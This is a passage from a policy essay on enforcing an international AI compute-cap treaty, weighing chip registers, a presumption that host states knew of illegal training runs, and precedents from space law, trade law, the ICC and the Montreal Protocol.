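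Electricity use provides a rougher check. Country A's site should draw about 16 MW. If the register listed only 6,000 chips there, the expected draw would be 8.4 MW, and the power company's records would not match the entry. The European Union already requires data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment to report their energy use. But other machines also use power, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misidentifies other work as AI training. An unexplained reading is mainly a reason to send inspectors to the site to count the chips.

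These comparisons also make it harder for a government to remain ignorant. Once the verifier sends Country A's ministry the serial numbers of 5,000 missing chips, the ministry knows they are missing. If it then does nothing for six months, it can't blame its inaction on the company that failed to declare them.

### Secrecy, cost and small owners

A complete register would be a list of a country's most valuable computing sites, which would interest spies, thieves and military planners. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in declared sites being easier to watch and, if a state persists in violating the agreement, to disable. Governments that have to supply the addresses may see this as a disadvantage. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts such as location and capacity could reveal strategically sensitive information. Because the technical body must pass everything on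 to the United States and China, every other party would in effect be giving its list to both.

States have exchanged more sensitive lists than a register of AI chips. Under the 1991 START I treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union shared the coordinates of their declared strategic arms in a classified agreement. An AI treaty could reduce the risk of sharing a chip register by asking governments to file only the totals for each site and keep the serial numbers at home, where inspectors could read them for sites chosen at random. Each government would have to deposit a sealed copy of its records first, so that it couldn't change them after learning which sites the inspectors had chosen.

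Filing the returns would cost little compared with the chips, but checking them takes staff. If Country A had 300 registered clusters and an official spent one day on each quarterly update, the work would take 1,200 days a year, or five to six people, and its AI office has only four. Some checks are cheaper. Ansari cites an estimate that a system for confirming where chips are would cost less than $1 million over several years. It would measure how quickly the chips respond to signals from a few dozen servers.

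Small owners would bear a heavier burden. A university with 24 H100s might have to move them to a larger declared site and use them remotely, which Scher and colleagues compare to ordinary cloud computing. Moving the chips helps inspectors, but it isn't necessary to prevent deniability, because a government that has the university's register entry already knows about the chips. A treaty aimed mainly at deniability could require small owners to register their chips without moving them.

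### The government's choice with a register

In the model used earlier, a register matters mainly because outsiders can learn from it where to look. If it doubles the chance that they detect an uninterrupted violation, from 0.4 to 0.8, the penalty for ignorance, N, has to exceed (10 + 2/0.3) / 0.8 ≈ 20.8 before monitoring becomes the better choice. That is half the earlier figure of 41.7.

| Chance that outsiders detect the violation | Penalty for ignorance needed | Result of not monitoring when N = 10 |
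|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 41.7 | +1.8 |
| 0.5 | 33.3 | +1.5 |
| 0.8 | 20.8 | +0.6 |
| 1.0 | 16.7 | 0 |

Monitoring still yields −2, so at N = 10 a register alone does not change the government's choice. This holds even if detection is certain, because a government that doesn't monitor breaks even on violations and saves the cost of inspectors. A 0.8 chance of detection is also generous if nobody checks what the chips are doing. If the company misdescribes its run, the chance might rise only to 0.5.

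A register could also make monitoring cheaper, because inspectors would already know where the chips are. If this cut the cost of monitoring from 2 to 1, the penalty needed at a detection rate of 0.8 would fall from 20.8 to 16.7. A minimum oversight standard would be easier to enforce too. With a 50% chance that auditors catch weak oversight, and monitoring still costing 2, the penalty for weak oversight would have to exceed 5.2, compared with 7.6 without a register.

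The register's largest effect might be on N. Other states would probably have less patience with a government that had seen 11,700 connected chips in the site's entry and never asked what they were for. If their reaction raised N from 10 to 21, and outsiders detected 80% of violations, Country A's government would be slightly better off monitoring.

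## Should a treaty presume that a state knew?

Even with audits and a register of chips, Country A could deny knowing that a company was training an illegal model. A presumption of knowledge would make that denial useless, because the other parties would treat the state as having known about the violation unless it proved a recognised excuse. Under ordinary international law the accusers bear the burden of proof, as the Corfu Channel judgment confirmed, but states can agree on a different burden in a treaty. Some AI proposals already shift the burden, though onto companies. Scholefield and colleagues report that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who proposed a global compute cap, want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety".

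### A draft of the rule

In plain words, the rule might read:

*If a company exceeds the cap, and the host state had neglected an oversight duty that covered the company's site, the other parties will treat the state as having knowingly permitted the run. They will not do so if the state proves that a careful inspectorate would also have missed the run, or that it was unable to perform the duty and had accepted help.*

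The accusers would still have to prove that the run took place and that the state neglected a duty, but not that any minister knew about the run. In Country A's case, a whistleblower's documents could establish the run, and a missing register entry could establish the neglect.

To be excused, a state should have to prove something about its efforts, not its ignorance. A state can normally defeat a presumption by proving that the presumed fact is false, and Country A could do this easily because it really did not know about the run. It could open its archives, and the other parties would find no report or minutes. A rule that accepted this proof would protect the governments that drafters wanted to catch.

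The parties would give a state's failure to look the same consequences as knowledge, rather than presume that the state knew. American courts do something similar under the doctrine of willful blindness, but in a 2011 patent case the Supreme Court required proof that the defendant believed the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided learning it. The draft rule drops that requirement because outsiders could rarely prove it against a government. Drafters should therefore write that the parties "treat" the state as having known, so that no tribunal reads the rule as letting the state prove that it did not know.

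The parties could also presume less than knowledge, or more.

| What the parties presume | What the accusers must still prove | Consequence for Country A |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The run | The milder penalty for poor oversight |
| Knowledge | The run and the neglected duty | The penalty for knowingly permitting the run |
| The run itself | Only that Country A refused to cooperate | A penalty even if there was no illegal run |

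If a treaty presumed negligence, accusers would not have to argue about how many inspectors a careful government would have hired, but Country A would still gain from its ignorance. Presuming that the run took place goes much further. Baker and colleagues note that other states could treat a refusal to cooperate with verification as a sign of a substantive violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. Without such a rule, a state could defeat the treaty by shutting everyone out. But a government might refuse inspectors because the data centre is next to a weapons laboratory. Baker and colleagues also mention defining the refusal as a procedural violation, which would let the parties punish the state for refusing, the only thing they can be sure it did.

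### Choosing the trigger

A missing register return is the easiest neglect to prove, because the international verifier can check whether it received one. But the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires updates only every 90 days. If Country A's company installed its chips the day after an update, it would pass the cap on day 25, more than two months before the next return was due, and the government would have missed no deadline. The presumption would therefore also have to apply when a state fails to give the advance notice of chip transfers that the draft requires. It should exclude trivial errors, for example by applying only to sites above 1,000 chips and only after the verifier has sent a reminder.

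A treaty could presume that a state knew of a violation if the state had failed an audit of its oversight. This would cover governments that file tidy reports but never check them. However, the failed audit may have little connection to a particular training run, because a state can fail for reasons unrelated to the company, such as an outdated staff manual. Only findings about the powers and staff needed to inspect large sites should trigger the presumption.

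Refusing an inspection is stronger evidence that a state knew, because the government has made a decision about a specific place. In the draft, a state must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council's call for a challenge inspection, so a refusal would be easy to establish. A government could refuse less openly by objecting to the inspectors, since the draft gives it a say over who comes. An American or Chinese veto could also stop the Council from calling an inspection.

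An ignored warning may be the fairest trigger for the presumption. If another party sends Country A the site's address, the number of chips and the suspected dates, the government has actual notice of the allegation. Under Article XI of the draft, it must acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and explain within five days. A government that does neither, and doesn't send anyone to the site, can hardly claim ignorance. But someone outside the country has to suspect the run first. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a site with 100,000 chips could finish Country A's entire run in those five days.

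Baker and colleagues suggest a broader sign of guilt, a host government's failure to report a run, but this assumes appropriate communication channels. If companies have to report large runs, a government that stays silent has probably ignored something. If no company has to report, as in Country A, a whistleblower may well know about a run before the government does. A government may also fail to report a run because a company deceived it. Failure to report is therefore better treated as one piece of evidence than as a trigger, unless the treaty also requires each state to set up the channels.

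### Private companies in space

States have accepted a stricter rule than any of these for space activities. Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes them internationally responsible for national activities in space, whether government agencies or "non-governmental entities" carry them out. It also requires the appropriate state to provide "authorization and continuing supervision" of private activities. *Responsibility in Space Law*, from the International Institute of Space Law, notes that international law does not normally treat the acts of private persons as the state's own in this way.

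If an AI treaty copied this rule, Country A would be responsible for the run as though a ministry had conducted it. This is the most direct answer to deniability, because it would not matter what the government knew, and the parties would not need to presume that it knew.

However, lawyers disagree about what Article VI means. Völkerrechtsblog's *129 words and the weight of worlds* describes a reading under which states are responsible only for activities that the general rules already attribute to them. Country A would then be responsible for failing to supervise the company, but not for the run. Treaty drafters could prevent this dispute by writing that a state is responsible for every run on its territory "as if it had conducted the run itself".

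Space law is also strict about damage. According to UNOOSA, the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs, a launching state is absolutely liable for damage that its space objects cause on the ground or to aircraft, but in space it is liable only for its faults. The *Convention on International Liability for Damage* (1972) lets a launching state escape absolute liability only to the extent that it proves gross negligence, or intent to cause damage, on the claimant's side, so proving its own care does not help. States have rarely tested these rules. In the best-known claim, Canada sought compensation after the nuclear-powered satellite Cosmos 954 broke up over its territory in 1978. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million, but the satellite belonged to the state, not to a company.

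Strict responsibility was easier to accept for rockets because other states can see a launch, and a government that licenses one knows about it. A training run is easier to hide because it can take place in a building used for lawful work on other days. Strict responsibility would also treat Country A the same as a government with 40 inspectors that a company had deceived with forged records. The rule would suit the duty to declare large chip sites better than the cap, since sites are easier to find than runs.

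### Exporters who withhold their records

Trade officials face a similar problem when they investigate dumping, which means selling goods abroad below their normal price. The evidence is in the exporter's own accounts, which the exporter may not hand over. The World Trade Organization's Anti-Dumping Agreement then lets investigators base their decision on the "facts available", and an exporter that withholds information risks a worse result than one that cooperates.

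American law lets investigators go further and choose unfavourable facts when an exporter has not cooperated to the best of its ability. In *Nippon Steel v. United States* (2003), a federal appeals court held that this standard allows for mistakes but does not excuse carelessness or inadequate record keeping. Investigators do not need to show that the exporter intended to withhold information.

If the treaty let other parties draw inferences from missing records, they would not need to decide whether Country A's government was careless or had arranged not to know, because it would bear the consequences either way. If nobody could produce usage logs for the site for 100 days, the other parties could assume that all 11,700 chips spent that time on training, which comes to about 4 × 10^25 FLOP at the speed assumed earlier. But under WTO rulings, investigators should use this power to fill gaps,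 not to punish. Missing logs could justify an estimate of the run's size, but not a finding that a minister had ordered it.

### Goods from Xinjiang

The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which the US Congress passed in 2021, contains a rebuttable presumption. American customs officers must presume that forced labour went into any goods made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region, or by companies on an official list, and must keep those goods out. To rebut this, an importer must follow official guidance, answer all of the officers' questions, and provide "clear and convincing" evidence that the goods were made without forced labour, a standard well above "more likely than not".

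Congress shifted the burden of proof to importers partly because outsiders could not investigate freely in Xinjiang, where several auditing firms had stopped working in 2020. Importers can't investigate freely there either, but they choose their suppliers and can buy elsewhere.

Importers have almost never met this standard. When officers release goods they have stopped, the importer has usually shown that the goods have no connection to Xinjiang, so the presumption does not apply. The presumption therefore works much like a ban on imports from the region, which may be what Congress wanted. A state that hosts AI companies could not avoid such a presumption by changing suppliers, so a treaty with the same standard of proof would come close to strict responsibility. A standard of "more likely than not" would be fairer, especially as the state would be proving what its own inspectors did.

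Suppose the company in Country B, the neighbour with 40 inspectors, split an illegal run among three sites and forged the customer records. Country B could produce its reporting law, the dates of its visits, the forged records and its written questions about the unusually fast connections between the chips. Country A could produce none of these. Country A could argue that good inspectors would have missed its company's run too, but this is hard to believe when the run took place undisguised at a single site.

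### The presumption already in the draft agreement

Article II(2)(a) of Scher and colleagues' draft treaty contains a presumption about a project's purpose, but not about whether the government knew of it. The parties assume that any unauthorised AI development above the treaty's limits has "the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Country A's run is 40 times the draft's cap, so its company could not defend itself by saying that it only wanted a better chatbot.

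This matters because Article XII permits a party to take "Protective Actions" against activities aimed at developing superintelligence. These can include cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. The party needs credible evidence of the activity, and the action must be necessary and proportionate. But because the parties assume that the activity has this aim, one of them could attack Country A's data centre without anyone asking what Country A's government knew.

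| Rule | What sets it off | Consequence | How to escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, on the strict reading | A private space activity that breaks the treaty | The state is responsible as if the activity were its own | No excuse based on care |
| Trade investigations | An exporter withholds information | Investigators use other facts, which may be unfavourable | Cooperate to the best of one's ability |
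| Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act | A link to Xinjiang or a listed company | Officers bar the goods | Clear and convincing evidence, or proof that there is no link |
| Article II(2)(a) of the draft agreement | Unauthorised development above the limits | The parties assume an aim to build superintelligence | None stated |
| The rule drafted above | An illegal run plus a neglected duty | The parties treat the state as having known | Proof of careful oversight, or of inability and accepted help |

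### The government's choice under a presumption

In the model used earlier, outsiders who detected a violation imposed a penalty of 50 on a government that knew and 10 on one that did not. A presumption of knowledge raises the second penalty to 50:

- Do not monitor: 0.3 × (10 − 0.4 × 50) = −3
- Monitor and stop any violation: −2

Monitoring is now the better choice by only 1 point. If the treaty presumed only negligence, the penalty would stay at 10 and the result of not monitoring would stay at +1.8.

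Monitoring loses this advantage if the state is also penalized for the violations it finds. In the earlier variant, where inspectors find violations too late and the state incurs a penalty of 10 for each one it reports, monitoring is worth −5 to the state and ignorance is worth −3. With these numbers, monitoring is better only if the penalty for a self-reported violation is below about 3.3.

How much room there is for such a penalty depends on how often outsiders detect violations.

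| Chance that outsiders detect the violation | Result of not monitoring | Penalty for self-reported violations must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −1.5 | Monitoring is worse even with no penalty |
| 0.4 | −3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | −4.5 | 8.3 |
| 0.8 | −9 | 23.3 |

If outsiders detect a third of violations or fewer, the presumption does not make monitoring worthwhile for a state, because the parties can apply it only to runs they hear about. If outsiders detect 80%, which might require a register and some checks on how chips are used, monitoring is worthwhile even with a penalty of 10 for self-reported violations.

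A state that reports a violation should qualify for leniency only if it halts the run and gives up the model. If it could keep the benefits of the illegal model and face a penalty of only 3, it could monitor, let the run finish and then report it, for a result of −2 + 0.3 × (10 − 3) = +0.1, which is better than stopping the run.

The defence must also be hard enough to establish. Suppose a government that never monitored could still sometimes persuade a tribunal to excuse it, and then faced only the penalty of 10 for negligence. If it expected to succeed in more than about 21% of cases, its average penalty would fall below 41.7, and ignorance would again be the better choice.

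But allowing no defence at all can discourage monitoring. Suppose that honest inspectors miss half of all violations. Under strict responsibility, the state is liable for the ones they miss, and monitoring is worth −2 + 0.15 × (10 − 20) = −3.5. Ignorance is worth −3, so a government that expects its inspectors to miss this many violations would do better not to hire any.

If the treaty fully excuses careful governments, the same monitoring is worth −2 + 0.15 × 10 = −0.5. This protects honest states, but a government then does better with inspectors who miss half of the violations than with inspectors who miss none. Evidence of care therefore has to show how well the inspectors work, not just that they visited, which is one reason to combine the presumption with audits.

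A presumption can therefore work if outsiders detect a fair share of violations, states are treated leniently when they report their own companies, and a diligent government can qualify for the excuse but an idle one cannot. According to ORF, an Indian think tank, the law on cyber operations discourages states from monitoring. A presumption would encourage it, because a state that monitored less would be at greater risk.

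### Unwilling or unable

The main objection to presuming that a state knew is that some states can't monitor AI companies. Treating a poor country as an accomplice because it could not find people to read training logs would be unjust, and might deter it from joining the treaty. The draft rule therefore excuses states that are unable to monitor, but a state that preferred not to know would also claim to be unable.

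The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), distinguishes states that are unwilling to act from those that are unable. Under Article 17, the court leaves a case to a state that is investigating it, unless the state is "unwilling or unable genuinely" to do so. Judges assess unwillingness by looking at whether the state is shielding the accused, delaying without justification, or conducting proceedings that are not independent or impartial. A state is unable if its judicial system has substantially collapsed or is unavailable, and it therefore cannot, for example, obtain the accused or the evidence.

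The International Criminal Court (ICC) tests whether a state is unwilling or unable to prosecute, and both tests could apply to AI oversight with little change. An AI office that reports to the ministry responsible for promoting the AI industry isn't independent, and a six-month delay in asking a company about 5,000 missing chips would be hard to justify. But a government that doesn't control the region where a data centre stands may truly be unable to inspect it. In 2013, ICC judges found Libya unable to try Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, partly because the central government could not get him from the militia that held him.

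Country A would struggle to show that it was unable to oversee its companies, since it has a functioning government and a data centre full of expensive chips. It also did not try. In the case of the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga (2009), the ICC's appeals judges held that if no state is investigating, the court can proceed without asking whether any state is unwilling or unable to. A treaty could likewise presume that a state knew whenever it had done nothing to oversee its companies, and the state's reasons would matter only if it claimed an excuse.

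The comparison with the ICC has limits. The court can take a case whether the state is unwilling or unable to investigate or prosecute, but an AI treaty should penalize unwilling states and help those that are unable. Proving unwillingness at the ICC also requires evidence of the state's intent, which the presumption of knowledge is meant to make unnecessary.

### Paying for poor countries to comply

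The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows how to help states that can't comply. Developing countries received about ten extra years to meet the original limits. Since 1991, a Multilateral Fund has paid their additional costs of complying, and richer countries agreed to give it $965 million for 2024 to 2026.

The Protocol also has a non-compliance procedure, under which a country that cannot meet its obligations despite its best efforts can report itself. A committee of ten countries then works out a plan with it. The response can range from financial help to suspension of some treaty rights. In 1995, Russia announced that it would miss the deadline for ending the production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). It received international funding, accepted limits on its exports, and stopped production by the end of 2000. Russia had a reason to come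 forward, because reporting itself brought money and a later deadline.

Help did not guarantee that governments knew what their companies were doing. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising for several years. In 2019, they traced about half of the increase to eastern China, although China had received money from the Fund to end production. The Chinese government stepped up its inspections, and emissions soon fell. The other parties did not need to decide what Beijing had known to solve the problem. But scientists could measure the chemical in the air from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, and they cannot detect AI training runs this way.

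A similar fund for AI oversight would be fairly cheap. By the earlier estimate, an office of 50 people would cost $7.5 million a year, so offices in 20 countries would cost $150 million a year, less than half of what the Multilateral Fund now receives annually. Hiring the staff would probably be harder than raising the money.

The grace period should be much shorter than ten years, because a company can exceed the cap within a month of installing enough chips. It could depend on the chips rather than last a fixed time. Under the draft agreement, transfers of AI chips between parties are presumed approved. The technical body could withdraw this presumption for any country without a working inspectorate, so that no large shipment arrived before someone could monitor it. A poor country would lose investment until the fund had trained its inspectors, but nobody would accuse it of anything.

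### An offer of help as a test

A standing offer of free monitoring help would make it easier to tell whether a state is unable to monitor its AI companies or chooses not to. A state that accepts could plead inability while its own inspectorate develops, but one that refuses would lose that excuse. The other parties wouldn't have to investigate its motives, because a state that says it cannot monitor but turns away free inspectors has chosen not to monitor, whatever its reasons. Country A refused such an offer, so the presumption that it knew would apply.

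Presuming that a state knew of a violation because it refused inspections is fair only if a reasonable government could have accepted them. Under the draft agreement, whatever the inspectors learned would reach the United States and China, so a country might refuse them only because it feared spying. The other parties could infer little from that refusal about the country's attitude to the cap. A country should be able to choose inspectors from several neutral states, who would report only whether a site was complying. A government that rejected all of these teams would have a much weaker case against the presumption.

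Some states would accept help and then obstruct it, for instance by delaying visas or giving the visitors an office with no access to data centres. The agreement on help would need a few measurable conditions, such as entry to any registered site within two days. The treaty would treat a state that repeatedly broke these conditions as if it had refused help.

### When the presumption is wrong

Any trigger will sometimes catch the wrong state. In the invented example used earlier, 100 states monitor their AI companies poorly, 20 of them on purpose. If an illegal run came to light in each of these states, a presumption triggered by poor monitoring alone would wrongly treat 80 of them as having chosen ignorance. Limiting it to the 23 states that refused free help would reduce the errors to 8. Suppose that 9 of the 15 deliberate refusers also ignored a specific warning, and so did 1 of the other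 8. Requiring both a refusal and an ignored warning would limit the presumption to 10 states, 1 of them wrongly included, but it would miss 11 of the 20 states that monitor poorly on purpose.

The acceptable number of errors depends on their consequences. The other parties can lift a chip embargo when new evidence appears, and extra inspections may clear a state that did nothing wrong. Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous findings from mildest to most severe: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of computing clusters, and partial penalties. The presumption could start to apply around the middle of this list, after the state has had a chance to explain itself.

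The treaty should state that the presumption of knowledge can never justify force. A military strike can't be undone, and a state's past knowledge is a poor reason for one. In an emergency, other states need to know whether the run is still going and whether the government will stop it. A government that really didn't know should be the easiest to persuade, since it can cut off the site's electricity once it is told. Country A's run lasts 75 days after it passes the cap, which leaves plenty of time to warn its government. If Country A refused to halt the run after a warning, other states would have evidence of its actual intentions.

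The draft agreement offers limited protection against a mistake. Article XII describes force as a last resort, to be used after sanctions and similar measures except in emergencies and time-sensitive situations. The attacking state must publish its reasons and stop when the threat ends. But the Executive Council reviews the action only after it has begun, and the other parties agree in advance not to retaliate against actions that meet the article's requirements. ORF warns of a similar danger in cyberspace, where a state could use another's failure of due diligence as an excuse to conduct cyber operations there.

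The American and Chinese vetoes make this worse. They cover the Council's "proactive" decisions. If those include findings of violation, the United States or China could block a finding against an ally that had plainly chosen not to look into its AI companies. Either could also block a finding that its own strike on Country A had been unnecessary. The presumption that a state knew would then apply mainly to states that neither power wanted to protect.

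Since 1995, WTO members have dealt with a similar problem by adopting the rulings of dispute panels unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. If an AI treaty worked this way, an independent panel would decide whether a state had neglected its duties and whether its excuse was good. The panel's decision would stand unless the United States and China both voted against it, so neither could shield an ally alone. A great power could still obstruct the process in other ways. For example, the WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.
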